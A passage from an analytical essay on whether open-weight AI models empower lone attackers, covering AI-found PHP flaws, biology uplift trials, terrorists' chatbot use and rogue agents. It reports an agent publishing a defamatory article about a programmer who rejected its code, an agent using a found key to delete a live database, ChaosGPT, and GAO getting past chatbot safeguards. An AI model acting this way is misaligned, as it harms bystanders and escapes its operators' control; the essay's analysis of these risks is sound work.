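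The PHP flaws led many website owners to shut down their servers. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists Wikimedia, DeviantArt, much of the British government and Japanese banking systems among those affected. The 70% figure is the share of websites that use PHP, and nobody has shown that attackers could have broken into all of them.

AI certainly helped to find these two flaws. Silcock, a software developer, reports that two security teams found both of them, one at the Californian company Calif and the other at Google's Wiz. The teams used the hosted models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and they meant to get the flaws repaired. Human auditors had already noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but the PHP developers set it aside because they had bigger worries, couldn't agree on a repair and didn't see how anyone could exploit it. Silcock thinks AI makes the most difference in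 cases like this, because a model can turn a vague description of a possible weakness into a working attack.

News of the flaws then leaked, and the PHP developers brought the fix forward by a day to 21 October. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, blamed Calif for letting out a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. By the time the official fix came out, attackers were already using the flaws. Silcock now assumes that an exploit may be in circulation from the moment anyone announces a security fix.

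The attackers may have used an AI model, possibly an open-weight one, to write their exploits, but the published accounts don't establish either point. Unit 42 withdrew the clearest apparent link between an AI agent and the PHP flaws, which was the break-in at the European government body. It still thinks an agent took part in that break-in, but can't confirm that the attacker got in through these flaws.

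Some critics think the danger was exaggerated. Silcock cites the argument that models report weaknesses too readily and produce "exploits" that rest on bad assumptions, such as that the attacker already has another way into the server. This is a fair warning about many AI-written bug reports, but it is less convincing for flaws that attackers were using within hours.

Black October is therefore weak evidence about what a lone operator can do with an open-weight model. It is better evidence that security teams using hosted models now find old flaws faster than the software's owners can deal with them. This indirectly helps lone operators, who can study every published fix.

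### Has anything really changed?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that the alarm had been overdone. He wrote that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for more than a month, had reached the level of Claude Mythos by all measures, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also said the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought cybersecurity incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of what was already happening.

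Lambert was arguing against predictions like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had also warned that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". Lambert's comparison with GLM-5.3 is a reasonable test of Wiblin's prediction, but a month is short. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and victims often need time to notice a theft. Defenders had also had since April to use Mythos Preview to repair flaws, time they would not have had if its weights had leaked on the first day.

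After Black October and the Firefox experiment, Lambert partly revised his view on 30 October. He largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, though he still believes people will muddle through. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had spoken soberly of a new era of instability.

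Lambert says he would be proved wrong if current open-weight models crippled digital infrastructure and caused substantial harm of a kind not seen before AI, which he takes to be the prediction of those who warn about them. He distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. Black October came closer to the second than he allows, because government websites and banks were among those affected, but the disruption was brief and far from crippling. At the end of October, hackers apparently stole billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert gives this little weight because the cryptocurrency industry was losing fortunes to hackers long before AI.

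His test would be hard to apply in practice. If a power grid or a hospital system failed, someone would have to show that the attacker used an open-weight model and couldn't have managed without it. The European case shows how hard it is to prove even the first part. His test would also miss a large rise in ordinary crime, because ransom demands and stolen tax records are nothing new.

Saxe worries more about the present and puts more hope in defenders, though he doesn't claim that they already gain more from open-weight models than attackers do. He observed in June that defenders had been using the best hosted models to repair flaws far faster than attackers had exploited new ones, and he concluded that restricting those models hurts defenders. A column in Lawfare similarly calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate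 on better security.

Two of Saxe's forecasts can be used to test his views, though he doesn't propose a test himself. He expected a black market to develop around privately run open-weight models, and he thought attackers would probably automate their work in earnest before the end of 2026. If police and security companies find neither well into 2027, he was probably too pessimistic about attackers. Testing his hope for defenders would require different evidence, such as a fall in successful break-ins at organisations that have adopted AI, compared with similar ones that haven't.

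Lambert thinks open models provide balance, and Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit from the open-weight model GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. Trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. But finding a flaw protects a machine only after someone has repaired the flaw and the machine's owner has installed the repair.

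How quickly organisations install repairs may decide whether attackers or defenders gain. Suppose an organisation installs a repair 30 days after its release. If attackers need 25 days to build an exploit, the organisation is exposed for 5 days. If a model lets them build it in 2 days, the organisation is exposed for 28. An organisation that installs the repair within 2 days avoids exposure in both cases. Faster attackers therefore do the most harm to slow organisations, which also have more repairs to install when defenders find more flaws. Over the years, old flaws may become scarcer, which would favour defenders. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side open-weight models will favour overall, and nobody has yet published the counts of break-ins and losses needed to settle the question.

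## Could one operator use AI to kill many people?

AI models already give beginners much of the knowledge that dangerous biology requires. In the largest public trial, they helped much less with the laboratory work. Users must also obtain the materials themselves. Terrorists use chatbots, but the known cases involve conventional weapons and planning. As of October 2026, nobody was known to have used AI to commit a catastrophic terrorist attack.

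### From intention to attack

Someone who wants to kill many people with a biological or chemical weapon needs information about what to make and how. They also need hands-on skill, because written instructions leave out much of what a trained person does by habit. They have to get hold of materials and equipment, and then find a way to deliver the weapon to its victims. Failing at any of these ends the attempt, so the chances multiply:

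*P*(attack) = *P*(information) × *P*(skill) × *P*(materials) × *P*(delivery)

Each term is the chance of completing that step after completing the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances are 20%, 5%, 20% and 25%. An attempt then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. A perfect source of information would raise the first term to 100% and the overall chance to 1 in 400, a fivefold increase that better information could not exceed. The formula leaves out that people can retry a failed step, and that access to a helpful model may lead more people to try.

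The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo got through the early steps without AI. It recruited scientists, had a great deal of money and made the nerve agent sarin, as Bergen (2026) recounts in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. On 20 March 1995, the sect released sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Bergen concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge had built weapons of mass disruption, which spread panic, rather than weapons of mass destruction.

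Aum is one case, and its scientists had no AI to ask when something went wrong. Biology may also differ from chemistry at the last step, because people who catch a contagious disease spread it themselves. That is one reason most research on AI and mass killing is about biology.

### What a model can teach

Novices solve computer-based biology problems much more accurately with AI than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities. Novices worked on eight sets of problems, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone, and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had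 been given. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not using them to their full ability.

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it tried to make the model dangerous to find out what an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but can't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI retrained the model until it refused almost nothing, which did not make it less capable, and then trained it further in biology and in using the web. A lone hobbyist could not afford this, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what one operator could do with the model at the time.

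The team's own four tests covered planning an attack, practical know-how that experts seldom write down, mistakes in laboratory procedures, and experiments that had gone wrong. It compared the harm-trained gpt-oss with a version of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, that did not refuse requests. Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the know-how test and did worse on the other three. On four more tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was very good at long written answers and outscored human experts on one test. It remained worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

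OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the harm-trained model did not reach that level. OpenAI published the weights of the gpt-oss models in August 2025.

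OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it attacked its own model with its best training methods, which is a stricter test than the usual check of whether the released version refuses. A bigger limitation is that the result was soon out of date. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating a newer hosted system, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Given a lag of four to eight months, one would expect an open-weight model of similar ability by the spring of 2026. A developer applying OpenAI's rule to such a model could no longer reach the same conclusion. That wouldn't prove that the model can help a novice make a weapon, since OpenAI can apply the High label as a precaution.

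Wallace and colleagues also asked how much capability gpt-oss added beyond the models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model scored at or near its level. They had not trained the other models for harm, so they underestimated what those models could do and, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added. This is a fair estimate of the marginal risk from one release, but small additions from many releases can add up.

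The study also helps explain why filtering seemed to have no effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut. Halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result is only weak evidence against the stricter filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

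### A newer model that refused nothing

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in either field. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI found a milder difference, with GLM-5.2's safeguards blocking fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

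Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A slightly worse model that always answers may indeed be more useful to an attacker than a better one that refuses. But SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine, such as vaccine research, as well as weapons. A model that refused all such questions would be safer but useless for much of biology. The result does show that someone with GLM-5.2 doesn't need to remove its safeguards before asking about these subjects.

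### Beginners in a laboratory

High scores on written tests are worrying only if they carry over to laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of this question. Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

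Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them how to do the work, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included wrong ones. They could retry a task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many participants finished the three core tasks, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

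| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no visible difference to the main result, but only nine people finished, too few for the trial to detect anything but a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a model that cuts a beginner's chances by three quarters and one that more than doubles them.

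Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). In the invented example above, multiplying the chance of passing the skill step by 1.4 would raise the overall chance from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 290.

The partial results also suggest some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Its members struggled when they needed exact details about genetic material, which the models often got wrong. They ordered supplies earlier than the other group but, because of these errors, ordered the right ones only about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while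 people without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

The trial tested skill and, to some extent, information. It did not test safeguards, because the companies' safety filters were switched off, which makes it more relevant to an operator who runs a model without them. Every participant had a laboratory and a stockroom, so the trial did not test whether a beginner could obtain materials or deliver a weapon. It also lasted eight weeks, while a determined person could keep going for a year.

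Two differences between the studies help explain why the gain was fourfold on the computer but perhaps only 1.4-fold at the bench. One study measured correct answers, while the other measured completed tasks. A novice at a computer can also copy down what the model produces, but a novice in a laboratory has to carry it out, notice when it fails and describe the failure well enough for the model to diagnose it.

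The age of the models matters most when applying the trial today. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 has about the same overall ability as a hosted model from December 2025, several months after the trial ended, so an operator can now download a model that is probably better than the ones these beginners used. Better models would help more if the mistakes about genetic details were a large part of what held the beginners back, but the gain may still be small if the main problem was their manual skill.

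### What terrorists already do with chatbots

The most detailed evidence about an active terrorist group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of its main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan tactics, keep their operations secret and review missions. One former fighter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), explained why, saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, adds that her interviewees said the first use was years earlier.

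Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and 27 people aren't a representative sample of the movement. The published findings describe how the group used AI but don't measure how many more people it killed as a result. They are still strong evidence against the common view that jihadists use AI mostly for propaganda. Boko Haram is also a poor model for a lone operator, because a person at home doesn't have its experienced fighters to check a chatbot's advice or its weapons to apply the advice to.

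Investigators have linked chatbots to individual attackers too. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven people with minor injuries. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him only information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who brought it and injured four others. According to federal court papers, he had looked up explosives in an AI chat program. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying materials.

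Only the attacker died in each case. Neither case proves that AI made the attacker more capable, since people built bombs from public sources long before chatbots, and nobody can test how the attack would have gone without AI. If the prosecutors were right, the Palm Springs attacker still needed another person to get the materials.

Chatbots do seem to save attackers time. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained feasible plans for conventional attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. All four are hosted models, so someone planning a conventional attack may not need an open-weight one. But a hosted model's developer has a chance to notice the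 attempt, and GAO did encounter refusals, removed answers and suspended accounts.

### Why many terrorism scholars expect gradual change

Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), expect extremists to pick up AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with a result that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They put propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses, because terrorists seek publicity and AI makes persuasive text, images and video very cheap to produce. Their prediction is about most terrorists most of the time, so it can be true even if one exceptional operator does something far worse.

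The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical, describing many of the expected threats as hypothetical and shaped more by worst-case speculation than by anything terrorists have done. Historically, terrorists have preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Bergen's history of the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction supports this. After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney was deeply worried about a chemical or biological attack, and in 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons on large numbers of American civilians. The feared mass killing never came, even though terrorists had the motive.

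The record is a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts such an attack soon. It is less reassuring about the long run, because terrorists prefer cheap and reliable tools, and which tools meet that description can change. Chatbots now do. If AI one day makes an unconventional weapon easy to build, the same preference would lead terrorists towards it. Bergen allows for this in his article's subtitle, which mentions both "a history of hype" and "the possibility of a dystopian future".

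Other writers accept that AI will make attacks deadlier but think AI companies give too little attention to conventional weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) published a call for the companies to give conventional threats about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. One reason to agree is that conventional weapons require less skill and more easily obtained materials, so information and planning, which models are best at, make up more of what an attacker lacks. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, who study jihadist groups, warn against both panic and naive optimism. They think tools that make planning easier are especially useful to the scattered followers of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State.

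An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes a hypothetical conventional threat that involves open models. Cheap drones would run open-source vision software on board and choose victims by crude features of their appearance. Terrorist groups attack soft targets, so they often accept imprecise weapons that an army would reject. Refusal training would be irrelevant, because software that sorts images doesn't refuse requests.

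A conventional attack by one person can kill dozens or, at worst, hundreds, whereas an attack with a contagious disease could in principle kill millions. A company would be justified in giving the two equal attention only if the disease attack were far less likely.

### A pre-mortem on the first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich applied this method to AI-enabled terrorism in the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They hope to help prevent the first major attack of this kind or, if that fails, to better inform the discussion about how to prevent another.

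In an interview with Harvard's news service, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or badly hurts over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). The team took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. They are low compared with the disasters Bostrom has in mind, and a cyberattack could pass the damage threshold without killing anybody. A first "major" event might therefore be only weak evidence about whether AI can help one person kill thousands.

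The pre-mortem is mainly about mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, over the whole life of a model, that could contribute to such an attack. This puts some of the responsibility on people who never meet the attacker. For example, a developer can publish a model's weights without first testing what the model does once someone has removed its safeguards. A website can go on distributing copies with the safeguards removed, as Hugging Face has done. A government can leave both decisions to the companies.

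Casper and his co-authors end with two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. In the interview, Casper described the field of the attack as fairly predictable, since developers and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. He said the same of the source of the help, which he expects to be either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted frontier model.

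The expectation about the source rules out little besides a well-defended hosted model. After an attack, people would be inclined to call any model that had contributed "poorly safeguarded", so the expectation can be tested only if someone defines that term beforehand. GAO's results show that this is hard to do. Its investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards of four of the most widely used hosted models.

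Predictions about a first attack also can't be tested until one happens, however many years pass without one. If the attacker used a downloaded model, investigators would have to find the machine it ran on, with its files intact, to learn whether AI had played any part.

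## What if one operator sets an AI agent loose with no limits on it?

A criminal who uses AI to break into a network still chooses the target, but an operator can also give an agent a goal and internet access and leave it to act without asking for approval. People have been doing this since at least 2023. In the best-documented case of 2026, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, and it kept running afterwards only because its operator let it.

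Researchers discuss such cases as "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, defines this as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. This definition fits a careless individual badly, because an agent can't exceed limits that nobody set, and an operator who could stop it may not be paying attention.

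### Bengio's deliberate and unwitting builders

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls an AI system "potentially rogue" if it acts autonomously and could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so engineers can in principle build a machine that learns as well as a person. Such a machine would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself onto other computers, pool what the copies learn, and read far more than anyone can. Engineers already know how to train AI to pursue goals, and a superintelligent AI that pursues goals that don't strictly include human well-being is potentially rogue.

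The conclusion of this argument is only that somebody could build a rogue AI. Bengio's first example of someone who would is a "genocidal human" driven by hatred, a cult or a psychotic episode. Such people are rare and usually lack the means to kill on a vast scale. A public recipe for a rogue AI would provide them, especially if the hardware became cheap. Building a nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise, and the bomb destroys one city or region. The owner of a rogue AI, by contrast, could tell it in ordinary language to find a way to destroy humanity.

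Bengio also describes a builder who means no harm. In one example, someone asks an AI to fix climate change without making clear enough what counts as harm, and the AI designs a virus that kills much of the population because people are the main obstacle to the goal. In another, an army builds an AI to disable an enemy's computers, and the AI treats the enemy's people as an obstacle too. In both examples, the harm comes from a subgoal, a step the AI adopts to reach the goal it was given.

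Competition could produce the same result gradually. Thousands of researchers and hackers make small changes to AI systems and share the versions that work best. Bengio expects this to favour more autonomous systems, and thinks one whose main goal is its own survival could eventually emerge without anyone planning it.

The unwitting builder, like Dynomight's sloppy one, is the more worrying of the two if AI misreads goals this badly. The climate example is less convincing than it once was, since current language models can explain why a plague is an unacceptable answer. But an AI may understand what people want and still not pursue it, and some operators write instructions that encourage bad behaviour.

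Both scenarios also require an AI far more capable than people. Bengio wrote that this was "fortunately not yet the case". If most other powerful AI is safe when such an AI appears, Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that a single rogue agent would gain little influence, except where attack takes far fewer resources than defence.

### What an agent needs in order to last

An agent needs a computer to run on, and somebody has to pay for it. Renting one to run a compressed GLM-5.3 costs about $11 an hour, so one copy costs $264 a day, or roughly $96,000 a year. If the operator already owns a suitable machine, running the agent costs little beyond electricity. An agent without a willing operator would have to earn or steal the money to rent a computer, or break into other people's computers.

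Copies would protect an agent against the loss of any one machine, but what it can copy depends on the type of model it uses. An agent that uses a hosted model doesn't have the weights, so it can copy only its instructions and notes, and every copy still depends on an account that the developer can close. An agent that uses an open-weight model can download another set of weights from a public website, but it needs somewhere to put them, and nearly every hacked laptop is too small for the full-sized GLM-5.3.

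Whether a population of copies survives depends on how fast it spreads and how fast people remove it. As a simplified calculation, suppose each copy starts *b* new copies a day and lasts *L* days before somebody shuts it down. Each copy then leaves behind

*R* = *b* × *L*

new ones on average. If a copy starts another every 20 days and lasts 10, *R* is 0.5 and the population dies out. If defenders take 40 days to find each copy, *R* is 2 and the population doubles with every generation. Quick detection can therefore defeat even a fairly capable agent. But an operator who keeps restarting the agent can sustain it however low *R* is.

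The operator, the developer of a hosted model, and the company that rents out the computer may each be able to switch an agent off. If the agent runs on a private machine with an open-weight model, neither the developer nor a rental company can do so. Websites can still ban the agent's accounts, which stops it from posting there but leaves it running.

### ChaosGPT

The first well-known attempt to build a destructive AI agent was a public stunt. In 2023 somebody modified Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model work through a project step by step by writing its own next instructions. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes it as a macabre or entertaining experiment, depending on one's point of view. The operator told the agent to behave as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and to destroy humanity. It could browse the web,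 save files, run code and consult other agents.

Auto-GPT normally asked its user for permission before each step. Its developer warned that "continuous mode", which skips these requests, could make the AI run forever or do things the user wouldn't normally allow. According to Gridinsoft's *Strange Enthusiasts Asked ChaosGPT to Destroy Humanity and Establish World Domination*, ChaosGPT's creators turned on continuous mode anyway.

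ChaosGPT came nowhere near its goal. However, it used GPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards, through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have cut it off at any time. We therefore can't infer from its failure what a capable agent on a private machine would do. It did show that someone would give an AI the kind of order in Bengio's first scenario, even if only for an audience.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

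In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The agent responded with a 1,100-word article about him. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the article accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and that the agent later apologized.

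MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal agent on the user's computer. With the user's permission, the agent can handle email, send messages and fill in forms on websites. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) warns that with such broad access, a small error or false assumption can have irreversible effects. Hostile text that the agent reads online can also have such effects, so a stranger may be able to steer it.

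The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* gives his account. He had told the agent to find software projects and contribute code to them, and he rarely intervened. He denied having asked for the article or read it before it appeared. He said that when the agent reported negative reactions, he only told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the attack.

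He also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained no jailbreak. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it. The agent was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game." OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, so its personality can drift from what the operator wrote. This drift is a small-scale version of the unplanned variation that worries Bengio.

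Nobody outside can prove that the operator told the truth. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's analysis of the agent's activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that it was running unattended, but a person could still have sent it one angry instruction. Shambaugh believes the operator, but he thinks whether a person directed the attack matters less than people suppose, since both explanations are bad news. One of his readers strongly disagreed, arguing that a human almost certainly wanted the attack and that talk of autonomous AI gives such people an excuse. The reader is right that the answer matters, at least for prevention, because a vindictive operator would have changed the safer default settings that might have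 stopped a careless one.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually from people who had read its article first. He also pointed out that one person could run a hundred such agents and target thousands of people. That scale is speculative, though agents are cheap to run.

This operator did take some precautions, such as running the agent in a sandbox away from his own files. That protected him but not Shambaugh, because an agent that contributes to other people's projects has to be able to reach them. Dania Durnas of the company Aikido Security wrote of OpenClaw that "It's only useful when it's dangerous." The operator also switched among models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Companies can monitor the use of models they host, unlike models that people download, but that monitoring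 was of little use here.

An AI agent without limits can also damage its operator's own business. In April 2026, a programming agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, while it was supposed to be working in a test environment. Nobody had jailbroken the model or intended harm. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found a password-like key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database.

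Nobody knows how often private agents harass or deceive people. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common. Shambaugh realised that the attacker was an AI, but other victims may not.

### Can ordinary security contain such agents?

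Large laboratories have also had agents exceed their instructions. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) discusses three incidents from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI or Anthropic models acted against real systems without specific authorisation. It places them at Level 2 on a scale of five. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times (Arntz, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, 2026). No court has confirmed that figure.

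Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see these incidents mainly as security failures. They argue that known control measures, which restrict and monitor an agent whatever its aims, would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, likewise blames faulty test environments and says that security standards several years old would have prevented the failures. If they are right, the incidents are weaker evidence than they first appear that agents can overpower a careful owner.

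Kapoor and Narayanan think existing methods will fall behind as agents improve unless companies invest in new ones, and they expect more from such investment than from extra work on alignment. Their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that people could keep AI under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. But by September 2026 they thought they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

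They remain confident that problems will be noticed early, noting that rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This is encouraging, but someone had to find those tracks, and the agents in the main incident belonged to one large company and broke into another, both of which had staff who could investigate.

Most of the remedies in their summary assume an organisation that can be held liable and made to change its habits, but a hobbyist has no security department. They also propose easy-to-use control tools, which could help careless individuals if agent software came with them switched on. Of their proposals, defending against specific dangers such as cyberattacks works best against a determined operator, because a server with its flaws fixed is harder for an agent to break into, no matter who runs the agent.

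Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai reach a similarly calm conclusion for a different reason. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this judgement, but the known cases fit it fairly well. ChaosGPT and the PocketOS agent used hosted models, and the laboratories' incidents involved models on the companies' own systems.

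The evidence would be hard to get. Tse and colleagues themselves write that developers can't observe what happens to a model after they publish its weights. If agents on private machines were misbehaving more often, Z.ai would probably not know. Tse and colleagues do list the accidental loss of safety training through ordinary retraining as a risk, and that seems to bear on loss of control too. Concordia AI's own monitoring gives some reason for concern about models in general. A May 2026 headline in its *AI Safety in China* said that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

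Shambaugh answers those who trust the laboratories by saying that self-regulation is important but doesn't reach open models on people's own computers. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats loss of control as requiring a model to have a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and it multiplies scores for the three. With invented scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.01. If an operator runs the same model without monitoring, it has nothing to evade, which amounts to raising the last score to 1 and makes the product 0.05, five times as high. The paper doesn't make this calculation for private operators, and real risks may not multiply so neatly, but under this framework publishing weights could increase the danger without making any model behave worse.

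### Observations that would decide it

A controlled comparison could test part of the claim by Concordia AI and Z.ai. In a sealed environment, researchers would give hosted and open-weight models of similar ability the same agent software, tasks and permissions, and count how often each exceeded its instructions. They would need to include models stripped of their safeguards and models that businesses had retrained for innocent purposes. If the rates were the same, openness would not be making the agents themselves more likely to exceed their instructions.

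To assess supervision, which such a test would not measure, investigators need to know how long real agents keep running after their first harmful act and who stops them. If developers usually cut off hosted agents within hours while agents on private machines run for weeks, Shambaugh's worry is justified. MJ Rathbun kept running for six days, which suggests that the difference may be smaller than people assume, at least when an operator spreads the work among several companies.

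Kapoor and Narayanan's view would be stronger if laboratories adopted the known controls and the incidents then became rare, even as agents grew more capable. It would be weaker if agents kept breaking out of well-secured environments, or if a rogue agent hid for months and was discovered only after it had caused serious damage. The strongest evidence for Bengio's fears would be an agent that paid for its own computing, made working copies of itself and survived a real attempt by its operator to shut it down.

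This evidence can't be collected unless somebody reports it. Thallam suggests that Congress could require incident reports. That would help gather evidence from the laboratories, but an anonymous hobbyist whose agent has defamed someone has little reason to file a report.

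## How does the spread of AI among states differ from its spread among individuals?

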